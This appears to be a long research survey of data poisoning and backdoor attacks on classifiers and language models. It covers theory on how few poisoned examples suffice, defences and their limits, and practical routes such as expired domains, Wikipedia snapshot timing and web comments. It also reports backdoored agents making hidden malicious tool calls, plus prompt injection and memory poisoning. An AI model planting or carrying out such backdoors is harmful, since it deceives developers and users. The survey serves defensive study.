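the score must be above 1 after all, which is a contradiction. The classifier therefore has to learn the poisoned example. If the attacker later adds a large enough multiple of that example to any input, he outweighs whatever score the input had before.

The attacker does not need to see any of the developer's data, but he does need to know the largest length $R$, the size of the training set, the learning method, the setting $C$ and a limit on the model's output. If the model predicts a number instead of a class, he also needs to be able to query it. For neural networks, he needs to know the design and how quickly the output can change near his example.

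The condition also means that the length of a single poisoned example must grow in proportion to the size of the dataset, because $r$ must exceed roughly $n\tau R$ when $n$ is large. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, like those in CIFAR-10, a random direction will usually have a cosine below about 0.09 with all of them. The poisoned example would then have to be about 4,500 times as long as the longest clean one, and even a crude outlier filter would remove it. Peinemann and colleagues leave open whether a developer could detect their attack.

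Much smaller poisoned examples worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets with about 1,000 to 50,000 training examples. In the classification tasks, one poisoned example made the backdoor work on every test input. On spam, CIFAR-10 and a set of voice recordings, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean example, although the CIFAR-10 trigger at test time was about four times that length. The proof assumes that every clean example counteracts the poison as strongly as possible, but the effects of real examples point in different directions and largely cancel out.

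The same reasoning with $m$ identical poisoned examples gives

$$m > \frac{n\tau R}{r} + \frac{1}{C r^2}$$

If the clean data has a component along the trigger's direction, a trigger of fixed strength may need poison in proportion to $n$. If it has none, $\tau$ is zero and the amount of poison needed does not depend on $n$. In that case, Peinemann and colleagues also show that the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one.

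Even then, the count stays constant only if $C$ does. The formula above sums the losses of all examples, so the penalty on large weights matters less as the dataset grows. Many developers instead fix the penalty relative to the average loss, which makes $C$ proportional to $1/n$. The penalty then keeps pulling the trigger's weight towards zero, so the strength a single example needs grows with $\sqrt{n}$, or tenfold for a dataset 100 times larger.

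The neural network theorem applies to ReLU networks, whose units pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. The networks must have very wide layers and no constant terms, and their weights must stay close to their random starting values during training. Peinemann and colleagues say the result is most relevant to this kind of training, in which a network's internal features hardly change.

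### Networks that learn their own features

Real networks do change their features, and Seddik and Seddik (2026) argue in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* that this makes backdoors easier to plant. They study two classes of normally distributed data. The attacker takes a share $p$ of one class, shifts those examples by a distance $\alpha$ in the trigger's direction and gives them the other label. At test time, the attacker applies the same shift to inputs.

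A linear classifier gives the trigger's direction a weight roughly proportional to $p\alpha$, the share of poisoned examples times the size of the shift. The trigger then changes the score of a test input by that weight times $\alpha$, or $p\alpha^2$. To keep the attack equally effective as $p$ falls, the attacker needs

$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/2}$$

Seddik and Seddik then add one unit that squares the input's position along a learned direction. Training on the poisoned data tends to turn this direction towards the trigger. The unit's value on a poisoned example is about $\alpha^2$, so its weight is proportional to $p\alpha^2$, and its effect on a triggered input is $p\alpha^4$. The attacker then needs only

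$$\alpha \propto p^{-1/4}$$

If the attacker cuts the poison rate 100-fold, the trigger must be $100^{1/2} = 10$ times stronger for the linear classifier, but only $100^{1/4} \approx 3.2$ times stronger for the model that learns a feature. The table applies the formulas to a model with 93% clean accuracy and an attack meant to succeed 90% of the time. It gives trigger strength in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger.

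| Poison rate within the class | Trigger strength, linear classifier | Trigger strength, learned feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |

In both cases, the attack changes clean accuracy only by order $p^2$, so a developer would hardly notice it in test scores. Learning a feature lets the attacker reach the same maximum success rate, about 98.5% in this example, with a weaker trigger.

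Seddik and Seddik checked the exponents at poison rates between 1% and 36%, far above those in language-model pretraining. For the image datasets, they drew artificial data with the same average and spread as the real images. On the MNIST version, at a 1% poison rate and a trigger strength of 1, the attack worked 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. Neural networks trained with feature learning also needed weaker triggers than those trained without it.

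They present the law as the theoretical counterpart of the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents needed does not grow with the corpus. But for a trigger of fixed strength, the law requires a fixed poison rate, so the number needed does grow. Keeping the count at 250 in a corpus 22 times larger would require a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, or 4.7 times for the linear model. Yet the gibberish trigger was the same in every corpus.

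The law also depends on the clean data varying in the trigger's direction. The required $\alpha$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction, so it falls to zero if the clean data does not vary there. A string that never occurs in clean text is close to this case. Feature learning may therefore reduce the amount of poison that triggers need in general, while the absence of competition from clean data explains why the number of poisoned examples can stay constant as models and datasets grow.

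#### When a stronger trigger backfires

Seddik and Seddik assume equally strong triggers in training and in use. In practice, the attacker may be unable to make the final trigger any stronger, because a sticker on a road sign can only be so large. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, hold the final trigger fixed and vary only its strength in training. For linear models trained on squared errors, the weight that the model gives to the trigger's direction follows

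$$\frac{a\,\alpha}{b + c\,\alpha^2}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the data and on the poison rate. The weight rises with $\alpha$, peaks and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to fit them, and that small weight has little effect when the attacker later uses a weaker trigger. Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

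At low poison rates, $a$ and $c$ are roughly proportional to the rate, so the best training strength, $\sqrt{b/c}$, grows as $p^{-1/2}$, and the highest weight the attacker can achieve shrinks as $p^{1/2}$. With 100 times less poison, the attacker should make the training trigger ten times stronger, and even then the model gives the trigger only a tenth of the weight. This could explain why, in the face-recognition experiments, a fainter training trigger did worse than a stronger one with 115 photographs but better with 577.

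Flynn and colleagues also prove that for squared errors the best trigger lies in the direction where the clean data varies least, because the clean data counteracts the trigger least there. Seddik and Seddik's formula supports this result, since its measure of a trigger's effectiveness is largest in that direction, although they write that directions of high variance are easier to poison.

### Memorising a few repetitions

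Models can learn from a handful of examples among billions. A lack of contradicting examples or a sensitive feature doesn't explain this, but part of the reason may be that natural data contains many rare cases. Manoj and Blum cite experiments supporting the "long tail" theory, which holds that a large share of real data is atypical, so a model has to memorise rare examples to do well on similar ones. Training that captures a fact stated in a few documents will also capture a false pattern stated in a few hundred. Manoj and Blum distinguish this memorisation from their own measure, which counts only the capacity left over for inputs outside the natural data.

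If larger models learn from fewer examples, and this offsets the dilution of poison in larger datasets, then a larger model should need less poison than a smaller one trained on the same corpus. Bowen and colleagues found this on average in fine-tuning.

Halder and colleagues describe another way the effect of size could cancel out. In their solvable model, which covers general damage and not triggers, each training example affects one randomly chosen parameter. When there are few examples per parameter, $m$ poisoned examples affect only about $m$ parameters. If a developer enlarges the model and the corpus together, each poisoned parameter still gets the same number of clean examples on average. If only the corpus grows, each gets more, which dilutes the poison. Souly and colleagues saw no such dilution when they enlarged the corpus alone, but they tested only a fourfold range.

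#### A fixed number of gradient steps

Souly and colleagues conjectured that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, which would explain why poisoned examples are less effective when packed densely into batches. If so, clean data can help an attacker by spreading the poisoned examples over more batches. *Homeopathic Learning* found that adding clean data can strengthen a planted behaviour. Without any clean data, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model needed about 50,000 poisoned examples before it replied in German only to the trigger.

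The same experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the conjecture. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, a dataset with about 64,000 clean examples averages one poisoned example per batch, and the model takes about 320 training steps on batches that contain poison. Doubling the clean data raises this to about 390 steps, but the measured success rate falls. The clean steps in between must undo some of what the model learned from the poison.

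A simple model of forgetting shows how both results can be true. Suppose that each poisoned step strengthens the behaviour by $s$ and that every training step removes a small fraction $f$ of it. After $K$ steps that include $m$ evenly spaced poisoned ones, its strength is about

$$m s \cdot \frac{1-e^{-fK}}{fK}$$

If training is short compared with $1/f$, this is close to $ms$, and only the count matters. If training is much longer, it approaches $ms/(fK)$, and only the share of poisoned steps matters. A larger count lets training run longer before the behaviour drops below a given level, which fits the finding that attacks with 1,500 poisoned examples still worked with far more clean data than attacks with 500. Forgetting was slower in the Pythia runs than this model assumes, so the shift from depending on the count to depending on the share would probably be more gradual.

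### Predictions for the other goals

The table sets out what each explanation implies for goals other than a simple backdoor.

| Goal | No contradiction in clean data | Feature learning | Memorisation | Result in experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on one group | Poison grows with the group's clean examples | Models that can separate the group are easier to attack | Larger models need less poison | Mostly as predicted, but the smallest groups barely changed |
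| Preference on one subject | Flat count if clean text is neutral | No clear prediction | Larger models need fewer texts | Similar shift with 11 times the text |
| One wrong answer | Few similar images, so little poison | Less poison, if features respond to the target | One or a few examples | Three false captions among 3 million worked 40% of the time |
| Complex triggered behaviour | Flat count | Weaker triggers are enough | More repetitions, fewer in larger models | 250 documents failed after post-training |

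An attack on the smallest groups fails if the model only memorises the poisoned examples. A large network can learn every flipped label in a group and still classify new members correctly, as Gupta and colleagues appear to have found. Memorisation is therefore enough only when the attacker's target is a single known input.

Feature learning can make it harder to force one wrong answer, because training can learn features that separate the poison from the attacker's target, just as it can learn features that detect a trigger. This is why feature collision with one poison image failed when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers.

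#### Triggers that look like ordinary text

A trigger's success depends on more than the absence of contradicting clean text. In Hu and colleagues' agents, ordinary text worked better than a random string, though part of the gap may come from the different requests in which the two triggers appeared. Clean text that contains the trigger hinders the attacker only if it conflicts with the planted behaviour, as the benign dates did in the tool-call experiments.

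Features a model has already learned could also make ordinary text a better trigger than a random string. In Seddik and Seddik's analysis, a learned feature becomes the easier route for the attacker once its overlap with the trigger exceeds about $p^{1/4}$ of the maximum, where $p$ is the poison rate. That threshold is 18% at a poison rate of 0.1% and 10% at 0.01%. A language model probably has features that respond to a familiar kind of text, while a random string breaks into fragments with no shared meaning. This interpretation extends a model with one nonlinear unit to language models, and no experiment has tested it.

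#### Behaviours that need more than a trigger

None of the three explanations accounts well for why complex behaviours need so much poison. Manoj and Blum's theorem covers a choice between two labels, and in Seddik and Seddik's model the trigger only has to push a score across a boundary. A command is a sequence in which nearly every token has to be right. If a model gets each of 30 tokens right 95% of the time, it produces the whole command correctly in about 21% of attempts. At 99% per token, that rises to about 74%. Gibberish doesn't have to match any particular sequence. An attacker may therefore need much more poison to make the remaining errors in a command rare than to make the model respond to the trigger.

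Clean data can also oppose a behaviour without containing the trigger, because a triggered request still contains an ordinary request that clean training has taught the model to answer. In the one-poison theorem, the attacker has to add enough of the trigger to outweigh the input's original score, however confident the model was. Similarly, refusals and correct terminal commands in post-training data may give a language model a strong tendency that the trigger has to overcome.

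To separate these effects, researchers could insert a trigger followed by normal behaviour into clean text at several known frequencies, and find the smallest number of poisoned examples that works at each frequency. Repeating this with gibberish and with a fixed command as the target output would show how much of the increase in poisoned examples comes from clean text contradicting the poison and how much from the length of the output.

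## Why defences built on a poisoned fraction miss tiny budgets

Many defences require the developer to guess what share of the training data an attacker has poisoned. Researchers often test them at shares between 1% and 10%, which is realistic for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere. The 250 documents that taught a model to produce gibberish were 0.00016% of the largest corpus, and few methods that look for unusual data can find a share that small. Other defences limit the number of poisoned examples rather than the share, but they greatly reduce accuracy or need a lot of computing power.

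### Removing outliers

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) look for poison in the features a network has learned. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, then takes one class at a time, such as all images labeled "bird", and records each image's features in a late layer. If some of the "birds" are planes with a trigger, the network has learned to respond to the trigger, which shifts these planes' features in a similar way. The developer finds the direction in which the class's features vary most and scores each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The developer then deletes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

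The developer guesses an upper limit on the number of poisoned images and deletes 1.5 times that many from every class, because he doesn't know which class the attacker chose. With a limit of 250 on CIFAR-10, he deletes 3,750 images in total. When 250 or 500 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, the attack success rate usually fell to within a point or two of the rate in a clean network, and clean accuracy hardly changed. In one run, 57 of 250 poisoned images escaped deletion, but the attack success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%.

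Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. Let $q$ be the poisoned share of a class, $\sigma$ a limit on the standard deviation of the features in any direction, and $\Delta$ the distance between the average clean example and the average poisoned one. Removing the most extreme share $q$ of examples catches nearly all the poison if

$$\Delta \ge \sigma\sqrt{\frac{6}{q}}$$

The poison adds roughly $q\Delta^2$ to the variance of the class. If this is small compared with the natural variance $\sigma^2$, ordinary differences between clean examples determine the direction of greatest variance, and the scores depend little on the poison.

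At $q = 5\%$, the averages must be 11 standard deviations apart. If the clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, 250 poisoned documents require a distance of about 410 standard deviations in a corpus of 12 billion tokens and about 1,900 in a corpus of 260 billion. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller distance may be enough, but even without the factor of 6 the larger corpus requires almost 800. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of code and reports that attacks succeed even at a poison rate of 1%, which is about 6,000 times the share of the 250 documents in the larger corpus. Raw text also has no labels, so the developer would first have to find another way to divide the corpus into groups.

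Even a large share of poison can escape detection if its features look normal. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on a class containing 100 poisoned images whose features were close to those of clean ones. The researchers told the method which class to search and let it flag 135 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poison. Zhu and colleagues found that triggered images formed a separate cluster in a network pretrained on clean data but mixed with clean images in a network trained from scratch. Uneven class sizes also make detection harder. Lin and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10 with a simple visible trigger, spectral signatures caught 55.6% of the poison when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 29.7% when it was 100 times the size.

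Trimming defences such as TRIM use the loss instead of the features, but they also need a number of examples to drop, and they work only if the poison has a high loss. A model that has learned a backdoor fits the poisoned examples well, which lowers their loss. The gibberish documents might keep a high loss because random characters are unpredictable, but so would many harmless web pages full of serial numbers or garbled text.

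#### The price of removing 1%

Suppose a developer deletes the most suspicious 1% of a 260-billion-token corpus. At 1,680 tokens per document, the corpus has about 155 million documents, so he deletes 1.55 million. Deleting that many at random would catch two or three of the 250 poisoned documents. Even if he catches all 250, he throws away about 6,200 clean documents for each poisoned one.

Removing the 1% of documents with the highest outlier scores would discard unusual text, such as documents in rare languages or on obscure subjects, and the model may have few other examples to learn from. Losing 1% of the text would probably do little harm otherwise. The developer would also have to catch at least 150 of the 250 poisoned documents to get down to 100, a number at which attacks failed. At least 60% of the poison would therefore have to look more suspicious than 99% of the web. Reviewing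 the flagged documents by hand would be impractical.

The same rule takes much less work to apply in fine-tuning, where one percent of 100,000 examples is 1,000, which a few people could read. But they would have to recognise the poison, and poisoned examples that are correctly labeled or well written may not look suspicious.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) trains models on separate parts of the data and predicts by majority vote. The vote provides a certificate, a proof that a prediction cannot change unless the attacker exceeds a stated number of poisoned examples. A fixed function of each example's content decides which part it joins, so adding an example cannot move any other example to a different part.

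One inserted example therefore changes the training data of only one model. In the worst case, that model switches its vote from the winning answer to the runner-up. If the winner has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, then after $m$ insertions the winner still has at least $V_1-m$ and the runner-up at most $V_2+m$. The answer cannot change if

$$V_1 - V_2 > 2m$$

To resist 250 insertions, the margin must exceed 500. Even if every model agrees, the developer needs at least 501 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data. If 80% of the models choose the right answer and the other 20% all choose the same wrong one, the developer needs 835 models. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part.

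The guarantee holds for each input separately, whatever the attacker's goal. It also covers an input that contains a trigger, as long as the votes on that input have a wide enough margin. The certificates of Steinhardt and colleagues bound only the average error, so they don't guarantee the result for any single email.

The table shows how much this protection reduced accuracy. The last column gives the largest number of insertions or deletions for which at least half the test images were both correctly classified and certified. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

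| Data | Models | Images per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
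| GTSRB | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

On handwritten digits, a model can learn a lot from 50 images, so the vote can resist several hundred poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, the vote reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 95% for an ordinary deep network. For half the images, it guaranteed resistance to only nine changes, fewer than the 25 to 50 generated images that could force one wrong answer. Adding models weakened the guarantee, because the models each had too little data to agree on the right answer.

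Results are much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn features from all the images without their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy and certified half the test images against 392 flipped labels. This advantage doesn't carry over to raw web text, where whoever writes a document controls everything the model learns from it.

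#### Newer certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in a controlled way. If the Lethal Dose Conjecture is right, such refinements can't do much better than a vote among models that each have just enough data to learn the task. Some datasets have too little data for even a small vote to give a useful guarantee. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) could split its data into only about 10 parts when both labels and links between data points were open to attack, because both were scarce. It could certify hardly any predictions against even one poisoned label or link.

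The standard certificate assumes that a single poisoned example can always change a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many labels an attacker must flip to change each model's vote. Suppose ten models split eight to two. The standard certificate guarantees the result against two flips. If the developer can prove that changing any of the eight votes takes 100 flips, the attacker needs at least 300. On CIFAR-10, ten parts with this method certified up to 26.5% more label flips for the median image than 1,000 parts without it. Using fewer parts also leaves each model with more training data. However, the exact calculation applies only to idealised, infinitely wide networks and covers only flipped labels.

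*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models by having them vote on each token. It distinguishes between changing the output in any way and forcing a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models give 60 votes to one token, 40 to another and none to the harmful token. An attacker needs 10 poisoned examples to bring the top two level, but 34 to make the harmful token win, because it must overtake both of the others.

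Ghitu and Wicker could guarantee some tool calls by agents against an attacker who changes up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoor attacks, voting among models reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models to produce each token slows generation, which they describe as an open problem. Their guarantees cover the data used after pretraining. If all the models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor planted in pretraining is already in every one of them.

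#### A budget that stays fixed as the data grows

Voting is one of the few defences that benefits from a larger dataset. With 501 models, each gets a fixed share of the data, so the amount grows with the corpus. Each model would get about 24 million tokens from a corpus of 12 billion, 520 million from one of 260 billion and 52 billion from one of 26 trillion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for models with 1.2 million, 26 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Even the largest of these would be far weaker than one model trained on the whole corpus, and the developer would need 501 of them for the vote.

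### Filters need near-perfect recall

Some developers may prefer to screen examples one at a time before training. The recall of such a filter is the share of the poison that it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean data that it removes by mistake. An attacker can compensate for imperfect recall by sending more. If the filter catches a share $R$ of the poison and he wants 250 documents to get through, he must insert

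$$\frac{250}{1-R}$$

The table's last column gives the number of web pages the attacker would have to try to comment on to reach that count. It uses Graf and colleagues' estimate that about 0.13% of attempted comments end up in the corpus.

| Recall of the extra filter | Documents to insert | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 190,000 |
| 90% | 2,500 | 1.9 million |
| 98.4% | about 15,600 | 12 million |
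| 99.9% | 250,000 | 190 million |

If a filter catches 90% of the poison, the attacker needs ten times as many documents, but 2,500 is still a small number. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for training data that combines several kinds of input, such as images and text. It caught 98.4% of the poison on average over 19 poisoned datasets, with a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and its lowest recall was 90%. Three other filters caught 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4% on average. If TraceGuard caught false captions at its average rate, the attacker who needed three of them in a dataset of 3 million would need about 190. The filter would also remove about 160,000 clean pairs.

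Filters for plain text seem weaker. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most of the combinations tested found no poison, and the best recall was about 40%. The poisoned examples were ordinary-looking questions and answers on relevant subjects, so there was little for the filters to detect. Hu and colleagues' more effective poison was also ordinary prose, with no conversation format for a filter to match.

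#### A detector with a proven error rate

Lin and colleagues offer a guarantee about false positives. The developer briefly trains a model on the suspect images, adds random noise to each image several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps working despite the noise, so the predictions for poisoned images change less. The developer computes the same score for $n$ images he knows to be clean and flags every suspect image that scores below a low quantile $\alpha$ of those scores. The proven limit on the false-positive rate is

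$$\alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}$$

With $\alpha = 5\%$ and $n = 100$, the limit is about 6%. In the main experiments on four image datasets, the detector caught 84.5% to 100% of the poison but also flagged 1.2% to 31.2% of the clean images. The proof assumes that the known clean images behave like the clean images under inspection. That assumption seems to have failed in some tests, since clean images were flagged at rates above 6%.

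The detector has also been proven to catch triggers above a certain strength, but the proof depends on how the preliminary model responds to the trigger. The researchers made sure the backdoor worked before testing whether the detector could find it. Attackers who know which defence they face can often adapt their poison to it, so measured detection rates may overstate the protection.

### Checking the model and its actions

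A developer who misses the poisoned examples can still look for the behaviour they planted, which doesn't depend on how many there were. Pallakonda and colleagues tested four ways of detecting their agents' hidden tool call.

The most practical defence is to inspect each tool call before it runs. A small classifier, trained on unrelated tool calls, sorts the calls by risk. For each call in the highest risk class, a language model then reads the conversation behind it and decides whether the user's request justifies it. On about 10,000 calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a 2-billion-parameter language model lowered the false-positive rate to 1.73% and still caught every malicious call. The check took an average of 0.52 seconds per call. At that false-positive rate, an agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would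 have about 17 of them blocked by mistake.

The perfect detection rate covers only one malicious command, repeated in many conversations. It shows that the surrounding conversation did not hide the command, but other commands might be harder to recognise.

Anyone who has the model's weights can also sample its answers with much more randomness than usual. At the highest setting, poisoned agents produced the malicious call on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests that lacked the trigger, while agents fine-tuned only on clean data never did so in 12,000 trials. At a 2% rate, a developer who tested 1,000 requests would see the call about 20 times. But the researchers knew which command to look for, and a developer would need another way to recognise a suspicious call.

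Someone who can retrain the model on clean data with the same recipe can compare how far each model's weights moved from the original. By one measure, the largest shift was 2.2 times as large in the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agent as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as large at 8 billion. Standard tests of truthfulness, bias and safety did not distinguish poisoned agents from clean ones, because the tests almost never contain the trigger.

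### Matching the defense to the goal

Runtime checks can stop a backdoor that ends in a visible action, such as a file upload or a command, even if the trigger is unknown. They offer little protection against poisoning that makes a model favour one company, give a wrong label or produce gibberish, because none of these requires a suspicious tool call. Vote certificates apply to all of these attacks in principle, but for now they seem most useful for classifiers that learn from little data and for moderately sized fine-tuning sets used with a trusted pretrained model.

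A developer could also limit how much text comes from any one source. With a cap of five documents per website, an attacker would need 50 websites to place 250 documents. This would hinder someone who buys a single expired domain or runs one spam site, but it would do little against an attacker who posts comments on thousands of other people's sites. Partition and vote can also work by source if the developer assigns all the documents from a website or contributor to the same part. Each source then affects only one vote, however many documents it supplies, and the certificate counts the sources an attacker controls.

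Records of where each example came from and when let a developer who finds one bad example remove everything else from the same source, whatever the attacker's goal and however harmless the other examples look. These records don't reveal poison by themselves. Removing the effect on the model may also require retraining it without that source, which is affordable for a fine-tuned model but very expensive if the poison entered during pretraining. Further training on clean data is cheaper but unreliable against backdoors. It removed most of the planted preference in larger models, but the attacker's command survived three stages of clean post-training.

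#### Where a fraction is the right measure

For indiscriminate attacks, the defenses that assume a poisoned fraction are the better choice. If an attacker controls a share $p$ of $n$ examples, the vote needs more than $2pn$ models, so each model trains on fewer than

$$\frac{n}{2pn} = \frac{1}{2p}$$

examples. At 3% poison, that is at most 16 examples per model, however large the dataset.

Outlier removal and trimming are suited to stopping an attacker who needs many examples that conflict with the clean data. Removing extreme examples also lowers the maximum damage that the averaging argument allows. Tran and colleagues note that earlier robust training methods were designed for this kind of attack, and found that they did not reliably detect backdoor poison.

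An imperfect filter is also more useful here. To make up 3% of the 155 million documents, the attacker needs about 4.7 million poisoned ones. If a filter catches 90% of those, the attacker has to insert about 47 million to have the same effect.

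## Which poisoning attacks deserve priority

Developers have limited time and money for defence, and researchers disagree about which poisoning attacks to stop first. Many of the arguments are based on how much an attack costs, but it matters as much whether the attacker can get poisoned data into a training set, what they gain if the attack works, and how likely someone is to notice.

### Four opinions about the danger

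Researchers who study pretraining tend to give priority to triggered attacks on web-scale data. Souly and colleagues conclude that backdoors may be easier to plant in large models than people had believed, and call for more research on defences. Hu and colleagues warn that further scaling may make models more vulnerable, and that capability tests on clean inputs don't reveal the backdoor. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, an article for the US defence industry, overstates the result from Souly and colleagues when it reports that attackers need only post 250 documents online to plant a backdoor in a model of any size. Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters and put the documents into the corpus themselves.

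Other researchers doubt that attackers would poison training data when they can mislead a finished model directly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, argue that models become exposed to new attacks once they read outside data and use tools. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page that an agent will read (indirect prompt injection), or plant a false note in the memory that some agents keep between tasks. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes 2,614 simulated attacks on agent memory, some of which looked like normal behaviour until much later. An attacker can therefore get a delayed effect, much like a backdoor's, without touching the training data.

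Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, says that a hidden rule can cause the same harmful action whether it sits in a model's weights, its memory or a plug-in. He found no public record, up to 5 August 2026, of a complete attack in which someone planted a dormant rule in many agents and later activated it to cause destruction. He warns against reporting laboratory demonstrations as incidents, but also against dismissing them, because researchers have shown that each component of such an attack works separately.

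A third group worries most about attacks that influence a model without a trigger. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, coined the term "LLM grooming" for mass-producing false stories online to change what chatbots say. Graf and colleagues focus on false claims because these survive data processing better than artificial triggers do.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, make a case for prioritizing indiscriminate attacks on federated learning, where participants keep their data to themselves. Such an attack harms every user, and a rival company could profit from a drop of only a few points in accuracy.

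### Expired domains and Wikipedia

Most poisoning experiments assume that the attacker can already alter the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the images separately. Some of the domains have expired since the list was made, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from the same addresses. For at most $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each of the ten datasets they studied. For LAION-400M, that is about 0.15 cents per image.

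The attacker cannot change the captions, so he has to find image addresses whose captions already suit his purpose. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M, using only domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. The trained model gave the attacker's wrong answer for a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as explicit and succeeded more than 90% of the time. The earlier attack with false captions needed far fewer examples, but the attacker wrote those captions and the dataset was more than 100 times smaller.

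The researchers also bought some of the lapsed domains and logged the requests without serving any poison. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They then checked for signs that someone else had already used the attack, namely domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, the only match belonged to a reseller showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. This attack had been cheap and possible for years, and apparently nobody had used it, so a low price is weak evidence that an attack will happen.

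Dataset maintainers can block this route, whatever the attacker's goal, by publishing a cryptographic hash (a kind of fingerprint) of each original picture. Developers can then discard any picture that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets now publish hashes. The check also discards many harmless pictures, because websites resize and recompress their images. Of 2.9 million pictures from one dataset that were still online, only 1.1 million matched the originals.

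Wikipedia is open to a different attack, in which someone edits an article just before it is copied. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which preserve whatever is on a page at the moment of copying. Carlini and colleagues could predict that moment to within about 30 minutes for most articles. From this, they estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia. For Wikipedias in other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and editing limits would keep a real attacker well below these shares. They estimate that copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them.

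Wikipedia edits alone could not poison 0.1% of a modern corpus. That limit would not matter to an attacker who needs only 250 documents, although his edits would still have to pass the developer's filters.

### Comments, advertisements and rewritten pages

Most pretraining text comes from ordinary websites, where an outsider may be able to leave a comment. Graf and colleagues estimate that getting 250 poisoned documents included takes roughly 190,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.13%, counting every page the attacker tries.

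Nearly all of those attempts fail at once, because only 3.4% of pages have a comment section. Text extraction keeps 71.9% of the comments on those pages and the filters pass 5.5% of what is left, so the attacker would actually post on about 6,300 pages:

$$\frac{250}{0.719 \times 0.055} \approx 6{,}300$$

Finding them could take longer than estimated. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429, or 23%, let visitors post without an account. An attacker who could post only on such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages, which is still within the 100,000 to 1 million that Graf and colleagues consider feasible.

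The attacker has little control over which comments get through. The filters judge whole pages, and pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than poisoned ones (7.2% against 5.5%). Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise the comments over several rounds in response to the filters' results, but this did not significantly improve survival. However, they posted nothing on real websites, some of which may block automated posting or delete comments before a crawler arrives. Other developers' filters may also be stricter than the one set they tested.

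Buying advertisements does not get an attacker's text into the training data, however much he spends. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in crawled pages and found no text advertisements, because the crawler saves the page before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text the extraction software does not collect, and none of the text it did collect came from an advertiser.

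Paraphrasing web pages before training removes nearly all gibberish but preserves about two-thirds of false claims. In the test by Graf and colleagues, gibberish survived in 1.2% of paraphrased pages. If a developer trained only on the paraphrased text, getting 250 gibberish documents through would take about 15 million attempts instead of 190,000. Getting the same number of false claims through would take about 285,000.

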